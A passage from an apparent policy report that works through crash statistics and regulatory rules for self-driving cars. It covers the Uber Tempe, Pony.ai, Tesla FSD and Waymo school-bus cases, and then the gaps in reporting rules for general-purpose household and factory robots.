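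The California DMV wrote in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that it based the 50,000-mile minimum on testing data from companies that already had driverless permits, rather than on a calculation like this. It also wrote that it "will not solely rely on" the minimum. The miles do not have to be crash-free. Applicants also describe their safety case, and the department decides each application individually.

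The 50,000-mile requirement is still useful. A fleet that crashes ten times as often as human drivers has only a 13% chance of finishing without a crash, so the test will expose most systems that are this dangerous. The distance is also long enough to measure common problems. If a car brakes hard once every 500 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about 100 events, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Because the company has to test throughout its operational design domain, it can't cover the whole distance on a few easy streets.

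A mileage requirement can also limit the harm from the next stage. After 50,000 crash-free miles, the upper bound of 60 crashes per million miles implies at most about three crashes in the next 50,000. If a regulator requires a review each time a fleet's total distance doubles, the worst case for each stage stays at about three crashes however large the fleet becomes, provided that each stage is also crash-free and the crash rate doesn't rise. But California's 50,000-mile requirement only sets a minimum for the earlier stage and doesn't limit how far the fleet can drive in the next one.

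The figures for trucks look better than they are because the human benchmark in the table comes from city streets, while trucks will mostly use freeways, where human drivers crash less often per mile. Truck crashes also tend to be more severe. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a truck company needs 1 million miles before deployment, half of them driverless, and can drive up to 400,000 miles of each 500,000-mile phase outside California. The California DMV accepts those miles if the conditions are the same or "comparable", meaning similar enough in features such as road type, speed, climate and signage. The 500,000-mile bound therefore depends on a judgement that a Texas freeway is a fair substitute for one in Los Angeles. The department does not accept out-of-state miles for light vehicles, because it considers places like San Francisco too complex.

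### Two crashes in Austin

Carscoops' headline on the IIHS study, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), named the one city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. The rate in Austin was nearly 4% higher, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles.

Waymo had two crashes over that distance, compared with the 1.9 expected at the human rate. Its rate would have been 48% below the human one with one fewer crash and 55% above it with one more.

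Two crashes in 0.555 million miles are too few to estimate Waymo's crash rate in Austin precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles, so the true rate could have been an eighth of the human rate or nearly four times as high. The lower end corresponds to an average of 0.24 crashes over that distance, at which two or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end corresponds to an average of 7.22, at which two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

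The two crashes don't show that Waymo did worse in Austin than elsewhere. If its true rate there was 1.28 crashes per million miles, its average over all four areas, it had a 16% chance of two or more crashes.

The combined result is much more certain because it is based on 64 crashes. Its interval runs from 60% to 75% below the human rate. Some of the results for individual crash types are less certain. *Rise of the machines* gives Waymo's rate of being struck from behind as 40% below that of human drivers, but this estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

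### How many miles for deaths

Deaths are so rare that the same calculation gives very long distances. In 2016, *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they matched the human safety record. It used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and assumed 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

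| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Its death rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Its death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Its death rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | about 500 years |

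The first row uses the rule of three. For the second, the researchers calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileage in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With 5 billion miles, that chance would be only 50%.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough miles to prove the cars safe before releasing them. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode. A RAND commentary from the same year, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, said that cars released before anyone can prove they are safe might improve sooner and save more lives, but that a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

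Waymo has since driven the 275 million miles, most of them as a commercial service rather than a test before release. It had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports a pace of about 50 million a quarter. The human benchmark has also risen, to about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, which lowers the requirement in the first row of the table to 250 million miles.

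That distance is enough only if nobody has died. The California State Assembly lists two deaths in crashes that self-driving companies had reported to NHTSA by June 2026. The next table shows how each fatal crash raises the distance a fleet must drive before its 95% upper bound falls below the human rate.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, benchmark of 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed, benchmark of 2.2 per 100 million |
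|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 525 million | 286 million |

The higher benchmark comes from the IIHS data, in which human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on city streets. This benchmark counts a crash once for each driver involved, regardless of fault, which is also how a fleet's crashes are usually counted. That makes it the fairer comparison for a robotaxi, except for any miles it drives on freeways.

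If the two deaths happened in separate crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, Waymo's mileage in June 2026 was just short of the 286 million miles needed on the fairer benchmark. Measured against the national death rate, Waymo would not have enough miles until about autumn 2027, assuming it keeps its current pace and has no further fatal crashes. The evidence on deaths is therefore promising but borderline, and the choice of benchmark could decide the result.

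The number of miles needed also depends on how much safer the cars are. If Waymo's death rate were 20% below the national rate, showing the difference would take about 10 billion miles, or 50 years at the current pace. If it were 80% below, about 500 million miles would probably be enough.

Chance is no longer the main source of doubt about Waymo's injury-crash rate. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reported Waymo's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, about 182 instead of 1,023. Allowing for random variation, Waymo's rate is between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. Critics can still dispute the benchmark, and driving more miles won't resolve that dispute.

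### When the software changes

All these calculations assume a constant crash rate, but companies study their failures to lower it. Each update makes the earlier miles partly out of date. Most updates probably make the cars safer, in which case the old record understates their safety. But an update that fixes one problem can also create another, and the old record may then make the cars look safer than they are.

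If Waymo released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles before being replaced. That is plenty for measuring ordinary crashes, but even the largest fleet can't show from its own death count that its current software is safe. If nobody died in those 17 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would still be about 18 per 100 million miles, 15 times the national rate.

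Combining crash data from different software versions can hide an update that makes the system worse. In an invented example, version A of a fleet's software has 10 crashes in 10 million miles, and version B then has 4 in its first million. The combined rate is 1.27 per million miles, still well below the human rate of 4.06. But version B is crashing four times as often as version A. If the two were equally safe, version B would have had only about a 2% chance of 4 or more crashes in its first million miles.

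The IIHS result is also an average over several years of software, although 80% of the miles came from 2024. The data end that year, and Waymo has since driven more than four times the distance the study covered. The best reason to think the result still holds is that earlier studies of the same programme, with much older software, also found crash rates 55% to 64% below those of human drivers. A sudden collapse in safety is therefore unlikely, though a bad update remains possible.

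Miles driven in one city are also less relevant to a new one, because the streets and traffic are different. The IIHS researchers warned that their findings may not apply to places Waymo enters later, or to other companies.

California's rules address new conditions more directly than new software. A company needs new test miles to change its driverless testing permit, for example to add a type of road, a new area or a different vehicle, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. Inside Global Tech counts seven such changes. The 2025 proposal set the distance at 25,000 miles for light vehicles and 250,000 for heavy trucks. Its list of changes did not include software updates that leave those conditions the same. The department had also proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change, but dropped this after companies objected that "material"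 was unclear and the work burdensome. It can still ask companies for a description.

### Getting more from the miles

The easiest remedy is to record the software version with every mile and every crash. California asks for the version on permit applications to help it track risks, but comparing versions also requires the mileage of each. The comparison is fair only if both versions drove in similar conditions. A cautious company will try new software on its easiest streets first, which makes the update look safer than it is. The company could avoid this bias by randomly assigning the two versions to cars in the same city. Even then, detecting a doubling of Waymo's crash rate would take about 15 million miles on each version, or nearly eight weeks of driving by the whole fleet.

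Smaller companies can't wait for that many miles, so they may want to count old miles at a discount. Suppose a fleet has driven 1 million crash-free miles on its previous software and 50,000 on its new version. If each old mile counts as half a mile, the fleet has the equivalent of 550,000 miles and an upper bound of 5.5 crashes per million miles. If each counts as a tenth, the bound is 20. The discount depends on a judgement about how similar the versions are, and 50,000 new miles are too few to check that judgement. If the update introduced a serious fault, the right weight for the old miles may be close to zero.

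Companies also want to check results as they arrive, but repeated checks make a lucky pass more likely. A fleet no safer than human drivers might have a 5% chance of passing a one-month test by luck. If the company repeats the test on fresh data every month, the fleet's chance of passing at least once in a year is 46%. A sequential test avoids this problem by fixing the rules for stopping in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s. After each mile, the tester calculates how many times more likely the record would be under one crash rate than under another, and stops once that ratio passes a set limit.

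For example, a test could compare the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles with Waymo's 1.28 and stop when the data are 19 times more likely under one rate than the other. This keeps the risk of wrongly passing or wrongly failing a fleet to about 5% each. A fleet with no crashes would pass after 1.06 million miles, and each crash would add about 415,000 miles to that requirement. A fleet that had its third crash within the first 185,000 miles would fail. The company could check the result every day without making a lucky pass more likely. But the test assumes the crash rate doesn't change while it runs, so the company would have to freeze its software, restart the count after each update, or assume that no update makes the cars worse.

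Leading indicators, such as hard braking and system failures, can be measured over far fewer miles because they happen more often. They predict crashes only if their relationship to crashes stays the same. Injury crashes can likewise serve as an indicator for deaths. In the IIHS data for human drivers, about one in 70 crashes with an injury or death was fatal. If that ratio held for Waymo, its 182 injury crashes would have included two or three fatal ones. But the ratio should be lower for a system that is especially good at avoiding high-speed crashes, and could be higher for one that sometimes fails to see pedestrians. An update that makes cars brake later can also change the relationship between braking events and crashes. Regulators therefore need to keep checking indicators against crashes.

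Simulation is the only one of these methods that can test a new version over millions of miles before it reaches the road. Its results depend on whether simulated drivers, pedestrians and sensors behave like real ones, and whether the engineers have included the situations that cause crashes. A billion simulated miles can make random error negligible, but they can't correct an error in the simulator, such as a cyclist who always brakes in time. To find such errors, engineers have to compare the simulator's predictions with what happens on real streets, and they have very few fatal crashes to use in that comparison.

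## From a reported incident to a repaired system

How hard a known failure is to repair depends a lot on its cause. Pony.ai's engineers needed one evening to correct the rounding error that had caused one of their cars to crash, but Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses in Austin more than three months after the company announced a recall to prevent it.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system (ADS), and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't regulate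 companies.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and doing 44 mph. Full braking would have stopped it in just over two seconds. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
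| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

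The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second and then brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Besides the one-second wait, Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph if it had started braking immediately, and at a speed in the low 20s if the force had also built up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash.

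The safety driver, who was supposed to be the backup, was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars about five months earlier. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

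### What routine reports could have shown

Crash reports would not have revealed any of this. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, and in two, a passing pedestrian had vandalised it. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard, and in the other, the safety driver hit a parked car while avoiding an oncoming vehicle.

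Disengagement reports might have revealed one of the faults. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If drivers often had to take over for these pedestrians, detailed reports would have shown a pattern. But Arizona did not require such reports, and researchers discarded Uber's California filings, among others, because they repeated the same phrase.

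The suppressed braking was a design decision, so a list of events would not have revealed it. Under California's current hard-braking rule, the suppression might have made the software look better, because the car did not brake for false alarms that passed within a second. Someone reviewing the design could have spotted the problem. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate safety self-assessments from companies, and that Arizona make companies explain before testing how they would manage inattentive drivers.

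The clearest warning was in Uber's own video recordings of its drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. It rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible violation, so there were probably more. Even California's disengagement form would not have captured this, because it recorded when drivers took over, not whether they were watching the road the rest of the time.

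### Uber's return to the road

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later, in December 2018. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber had previously switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's radar and the Volvo's could interfere with each other. It changed its radar's frequency so that both systems could run. It also put two employees in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

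In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is good evidence about that crash, but Uber had little other evidence that the repair would work in other situations. Its cars were driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and still were when the NTSB finished its report 11 months later. Uber said false alarms had not increased since it removed the wait before braking, but its cars were now driving much more slowly than the car in Tempe, which had been driving at up to 45 mph.

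### Pony.ai's rounding error

Pony.ai's failure was much easier to repair. A diagnostic check had wrongly shut down the ADS because of a fault that had been in the software since July. Engineers corrected the check on the evening of the crash, October 28, 2021, and installed the new code in every affected car the next day, according to Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022).

Regulators took longer. The DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit on November 19 but let the company keep testing with safety drivers, according to the South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai’s driverless testing permit after solo collision*. On February 24, 2022, NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the software had a safety defect, and the company filed a recall report a week later. This was the first recall of an automated driving system, according to *Pony.ai Recalls Three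 Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software* (Hope, 2022). NHTSA also opened an audit into whether Pony.ai's four reports on the crash were accurate and on time (NHTSA, 2022).

A recall is a formal notice that a vehicle or equipment has a safety defect and that the company will fix it. Software can usually be fixed without taking the car to a garage. The date of a software recall doesn't show when the cars became safer. Pony.ai had finished its repair four months before it filed, while another company might file first and update its cars later. The form Pony.ai filled in has sections for the defect, its cause and the remedy, but none for test results.

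The repair probably held, because the fault lay in one comparison in ordinary code that engineers could test directly, but there was little driverless driving to confirm this. In May 2022, the DMV also revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers, for a reason unrelated to the rounding error. The department said the company had failed to monitor the drivers' driving records (UPI, 2022).

The recall report also describes no change to what a driverless car does after its ADS shuts down. Pony.ai's car kept rolling until it hit the sign. If that response stayed the same, a false alarm from another diagnostic check could have caused a similar crash.

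### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, and added a function that is supposed to detect conditions that impair the cameras, such as glare or dust, and warn the driver. On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began work on an update to the warning function the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

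The timing suggests that preparing the report prompted the repair, though NHTSA doesn't draw that conclusion. If preparing the report did prompt the repair, Tesla's late reports, which NHTSA is auditing separately, may have delayed repairs.

Four reported crashes in poor visibility prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024. By March 2026, it had linked nine crashes to the problem. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect that the cameras were impaired or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in which the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

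Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even for those three, this is a weak claim, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts in time. The other six would presumably have happened anyway.

There may also have been more than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Poor labels also make a repair hard to check. Finding out whether an update reduced crashes in glare requires searching crashes from before and after the update for those in which FSD was on and the sun was shining into the cameras.

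On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and expanded it from 2.4 million cars to 3.2 million. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). NHTSA is now also concerned about Tesla's updated version of the warning function, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

Two years after Tesla began work on the update, NHTSA was still trying to find out which cars had it and what it did. In a July 2 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked which software versions include "direct photon counting", a technique Tesla had said eliminates the problem with glare. It also asked whether the technique would have helped in each crash and requested Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode. The investigation was still open then.

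### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars sometimes didn't, but the federal order didn't require the company to report these failures because no crash resulted. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the agency learned of the problem from a news story about a Waymo that passed a school bus in Atlanta in September 2025, and it opened an investigation the following month.

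Austin school buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing them illegally. The school district had counted about two dozen violations by Waymo cars by January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Violations in other cities may have gone uncounted. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but this is weak evidence unless its buses carry similar cameras. In a June 2026 letter released by Senator Markey's office, two senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report incidents involving school buses even when there is no crash.

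On December 10, 2025, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. A Waymo passed another Austin school bus on January 12, and another incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month and later added a March 25 violation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It is unclear from the NTSB's preliminary account whether the cars in the January incidents had the update. Phil Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

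The January 12 incident shows why a software update might not have been enough. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

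The car had stopped correctly, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A repair therefore has to cover the assistants' training, the pictures they see and the weight the software gives to their answers. For example, Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus, though some cars would then wait needlessly beside parked buses. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

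Waymo points out that none of the incidents involved a collision, and says it is safer around school buses than human drivers. The company may be right. Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But there are far more human drivers, and neither count includes how many stopped buses each group encountered.

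The same gap makes it hard to judge the repair. Public accounts include three incidents after the recall notice, compared with about two dozen in the school year up to January. That would suggest an improvement if those accounts were complete and Waymo's cars had encountered stopped buses as often as before, but there are no public figures on either.

### Checking a repair to learned software

Pony.ai repaired its diagnostic check by changing one known rule. Engineers could list the inputs that mattered, such as two positions that differ by a tiny amount, and test them. Retraining a neural network is riskier because it changes numbers that the network also uses to recognise other things. A network trained on more pictures of school buses may get better at recognising them but also start mistaking yellow trucks for them.

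In a hypothetical example, a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses and 200,000 other large yellow vehicles in a month. Its old software illegally passes 20 of the buses and stops needlessly for 20 of the other vehicles. The retrained software illegally passes two buses but stops needlessly 200 times. Engineers who tested it only on school buses would see the tenfold drop in illegal passes but miss the tenfold increase in needless stops.

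To catch such side effects, engineers use regression tests, which run the new software on a large, fixed set of scenes that the old version handled correctly. Any scene the new version gets wrong is a regression. In its July letter, NHTSA noted that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a measure in its internal documents, and asked how Tesla defines the word and whether the definition has changed. The question is sensible because companies' disengagement rates depended heavily on their definitions.

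Engineers also need to test the software on scenes similar to the one where it failed, because it can pass an exact replay and still fail if the pedestrian walks slightly faster. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors, so the result is probably optimistic, but it is more informative than a single replay, which could have ended in either a collision or a miss.

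Even passing all 20 scenes would not prove much. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, software that fails in 14% of similar scenes still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row. Passing 300 in a row would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 14% to about 1%, provided the scenes are varied enough to represent what the cars will meet. If all 300 show buses in bright sunshine, engineers will learn little about how the software handles a bus at dusk in the rain.

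### From suspension to graded restrictions

Regulators also have to decide where a company may drive while it checks a repair. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV suspended or revoked the permits of only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, in the years when it had no other formal sanction. A full suspension prevents further failures, but it keeps the company from testing its repair on the road. A regulator may also hesitate to shut down a whole service just because some of its cars block streets.

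In 2023, the California DMV needed Cruise's consent to halve the company's fleet. Since April 2026, it has been able to impose partial restrictions without consent. It can limit how many cars a company runs and where, shorten operating hours, or require a safety driver in certain conditions, so it can match the restriction to the failure. If Waymo's cars were passing school buses in California, for example, the DMV could bar driverless cars from school bus routes in the morning and afternoon without restricting the rest of the service. It can also act against a company that doesn't answer a preliminary request for information.

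To get a restriction lifted, a company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. The California State Assembly mentions no fixed test or minimum mileage for this, so a lot depends on what the DMV asks for. The freeway order of November 2026 is a hard case, because Waymo had already taken corrective action on construction zones before the incident near Burlingame. Another description of a software change should not be enough to lift the order. The DMV could ask for regression results, tests on closures that look different from the one near Burlingame, and a count of the freeway closures Waymo's cars have passed without the specialist on board having to intervene.

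If that count reached 300 closures without an intervention, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1% per closure. At that rate, a driverless fleet that passed 500 closures a day could still drive into about five of them daily.

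## What is reported when a general-purpose robot fails

The DMV can ask Waymo how many freeway closures its cars pass, and Waymo can count them. A company that sells household robots could similarly count how often its robots carry something hot past a child, but no US regulator routinely asks for that number. The company also may not have to report a failure that hurts nobody.

A general-purpose robot uses learned control to do many different tasks, instead of repeating one programmed task. Many are humanoid, with two arms and two legs, because people designed homes and factories around their own bodies. These robots usually run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. In Figure's *Helix*, one part of the model handles the overall goal, while a faster part sends commands to the body 200 times a second. Physical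 Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes the main difficulty as getting even a simple task right in a new place, since every home has different objects in different positions.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Most published operating experience comes from factories and warehouses. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a robot from the Californian company Figure moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions for the robot. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics has its humanoid, Digit, in nine customer facilities and has logged more than 65,000 hours.

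Those hours are weak evidence about safety near people, because every Digit before the Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, had to work behind physical barriers. The Digit 5 is meant to work without them. It stops or sits down if it senses that someone is too close.

Tesla has begun making its first production-quality Optimus humanoids in Fremont, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, though he concedes the AI isn't finished. China's industry ministry wants companies to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

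Robot deployment in homes is at an earlier stage. The company 1X sells a 66-pound humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. The first robots from its California factory went to internal and home testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. 1X planned to reach private customers by the end of 2026 (heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*).

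Figure published the most informative home test in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 homes they had never entered, and completed 56% of attempts. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass, and that a single human intervention for safety counted as a failure. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but a safety engineer can learn little from the 44% failure rate, because it combines forgotten toys with cases where someone had to stop the robot.

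Remote operators do some of the robots' work. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X's launch statement, says owners can schedule a company "Expert" to guide NEO through chores it doesn't know, but doesn't estimate how often this would happen. When the Wall Street Journal tried a NEO in October 2025, an operator with a headset in another room was controlling it, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). The same site checked ten of the makers' own videos a year later. Three were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, five were unlabelled, and the site couldn't check the last. Without knowing who or what was in control, an outsider can't tell whether a failure was caused by the software or the operator, as with Tesla's two remote-driving crashes.

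### How robots differ from cars

| | Self-driving cars | General-purpose robots |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | California requires testing and deployment permits | No comparable permit in US homes or workplaces |
| Outside record | Police reports and insurance claims | Often none unless someone needs medical care |
| Exposure | Miles | No agreed unit |
| Human benchmark | Crashes per mile | None agreed |
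| Witnesses | Other road users and their cameras | The household or a few co-workers |
| Physical contact | Nearly always a failure | Often part of the job |
| Loss of balance | Rarely an issue | A legged robot can fall on someone |
| Tasks | Driving, within stated conditions | Customers can ask for new ones |

The federal crash order works because an impact is easy to define and almost always unwanted. But a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them, so its maker would have to judge whether it gripped too hard. That is closer to deciding whether a human driver needed to take over from a self-driving car than to recognizing that a crash happened.

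Without a common unit, even honest records are hard to compare. Suppose a laundry robot finishes 10,000 small tasks in 1,000 hours and drops 50 things, while a kitchen robot finishes 1,000 tasks in 1,000 hours and drops 20. The laundry robot drops two and a half times as many things per hour but a quarter as many per task, and neither rate accounts for the difference between dropping a towel and dropping a pan.

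Robots also accumulate hours slowly. If Digit's 65,000 hours had included no serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 46 per million hours by the rule of three, or one every 11 years of full-time work. We have no obvious human rate to compare with that. Workplace statistics count the injuries workers suffer, not how often one worker hurts another, and nobody records how often people drop things at home.

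Falls are a hazard that cars don't have. A car that loses power can usually brake to a halt, but a balancing robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the motors could make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Unitree's H2 humanoid weighs 70 kg and stands 1.8 metres tall. If its centre of mass fell 80 centimetres, it would release about 550 joules, roughly as much as a 9 kg weight dropped from 6 metres. NEO would release less than half of that, which is a good argument for light robots in homes.

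Waymo's passengers can choose a destination but can't give the car a different job, whereas the owner of a general-purpose robot might ask for something its maker has never tested anything like, such as carrying a fish tank downstairs.

### Where a report would go today

In a hypothetical example, a home robot loses its grip on a hot cast-iron pan while carrying it from the stove to the sink. The pan lands a foot from a four-year-old, but nobody is hurt. The table shows how existing reporting channels would handle this event and a worse version of it.

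| Channel | Main trigger | The pan misses the child | The pan burns the child, who goes into hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace-injury report | An employee dies, enters hospital for treatment, or loses a limb or an eye | No report | No report, because the child isn't an employee |
| US consumer-product defect report | A company has information suggesting a hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Only if the company learns of it and judges it serious enough | Likely, if the company learns of it |
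| EU product-safety report | A product causes death or serious harm to health | No accident report | Report |
| EU machinery rules, from January 2027 | The maker has reason to think a machine breaks the rules and presents a risk | Depends on the maker's assessment | Depends on the maker's assessment |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system causes a serious incident | No report | Not yet, and later only if the robot's AI counts as high-risk |
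| US medical-device report | A device may have contributed to death or serious injury, or could do so if a malfunction recurred | No report for an ordinary household robot | No report for an ordinary household robot |

The workplace rule has the clearest triggers. Under eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, an employer must report a death within eight hours and a hospitalization, amputation or eye loss within 24. A hospital admission counts only if it happens within 24 hours of the incident and involves treatment. If a robot knocks over a warehouse worker on Monday and a hospital admits the worker on Wednesday, the employer doesn't have to report the admission. Reports must include the place, the time and a brief description, but employers don't have to say whether a robot was involved or who was controlling it.

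Even an adult working in the house may fall outside the rule. If the pan caused a nanny to lose an eye, an agency that employed her would have to report the injury. Parents who employed her directly would not, because OSHA's *Policy as to domestic household employment activities in private residences* exempts people who hire someone for ordinary household tasks in their own home.

The consumer-product rule fits the dropped pan best. Companies must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a hazardous defect. If they aren't sure, they can take about ten working days to investigate. The company may never hear about the pan if the robot doesn't upload its data. If it does hear, it could decide that the robot had no defect and blame the remote operator, or the owner for requesting an unsuitable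 task. The law generally keeps a company's report confidential until the commission acts or the company agrees to a remedy. The parents can file their own report in the commission's public database, but they may not think to do so after a near miss.

The EU's general product-safety rules have applied since December 13, 2024, and its new Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. Lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Whether a home robot would be covered depends on its purpose and legal classification.

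Only the medical-device rule clearly covers failures that hurt no one. A US manufacturer must report a malfunction within 30 days if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A company that sold a robot to lift patients would need to treat it as a medical device, and might have to report a slipping grip. It would not have to report the same fault if it sold the same robot to carry pans.

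### The surgical-robot record

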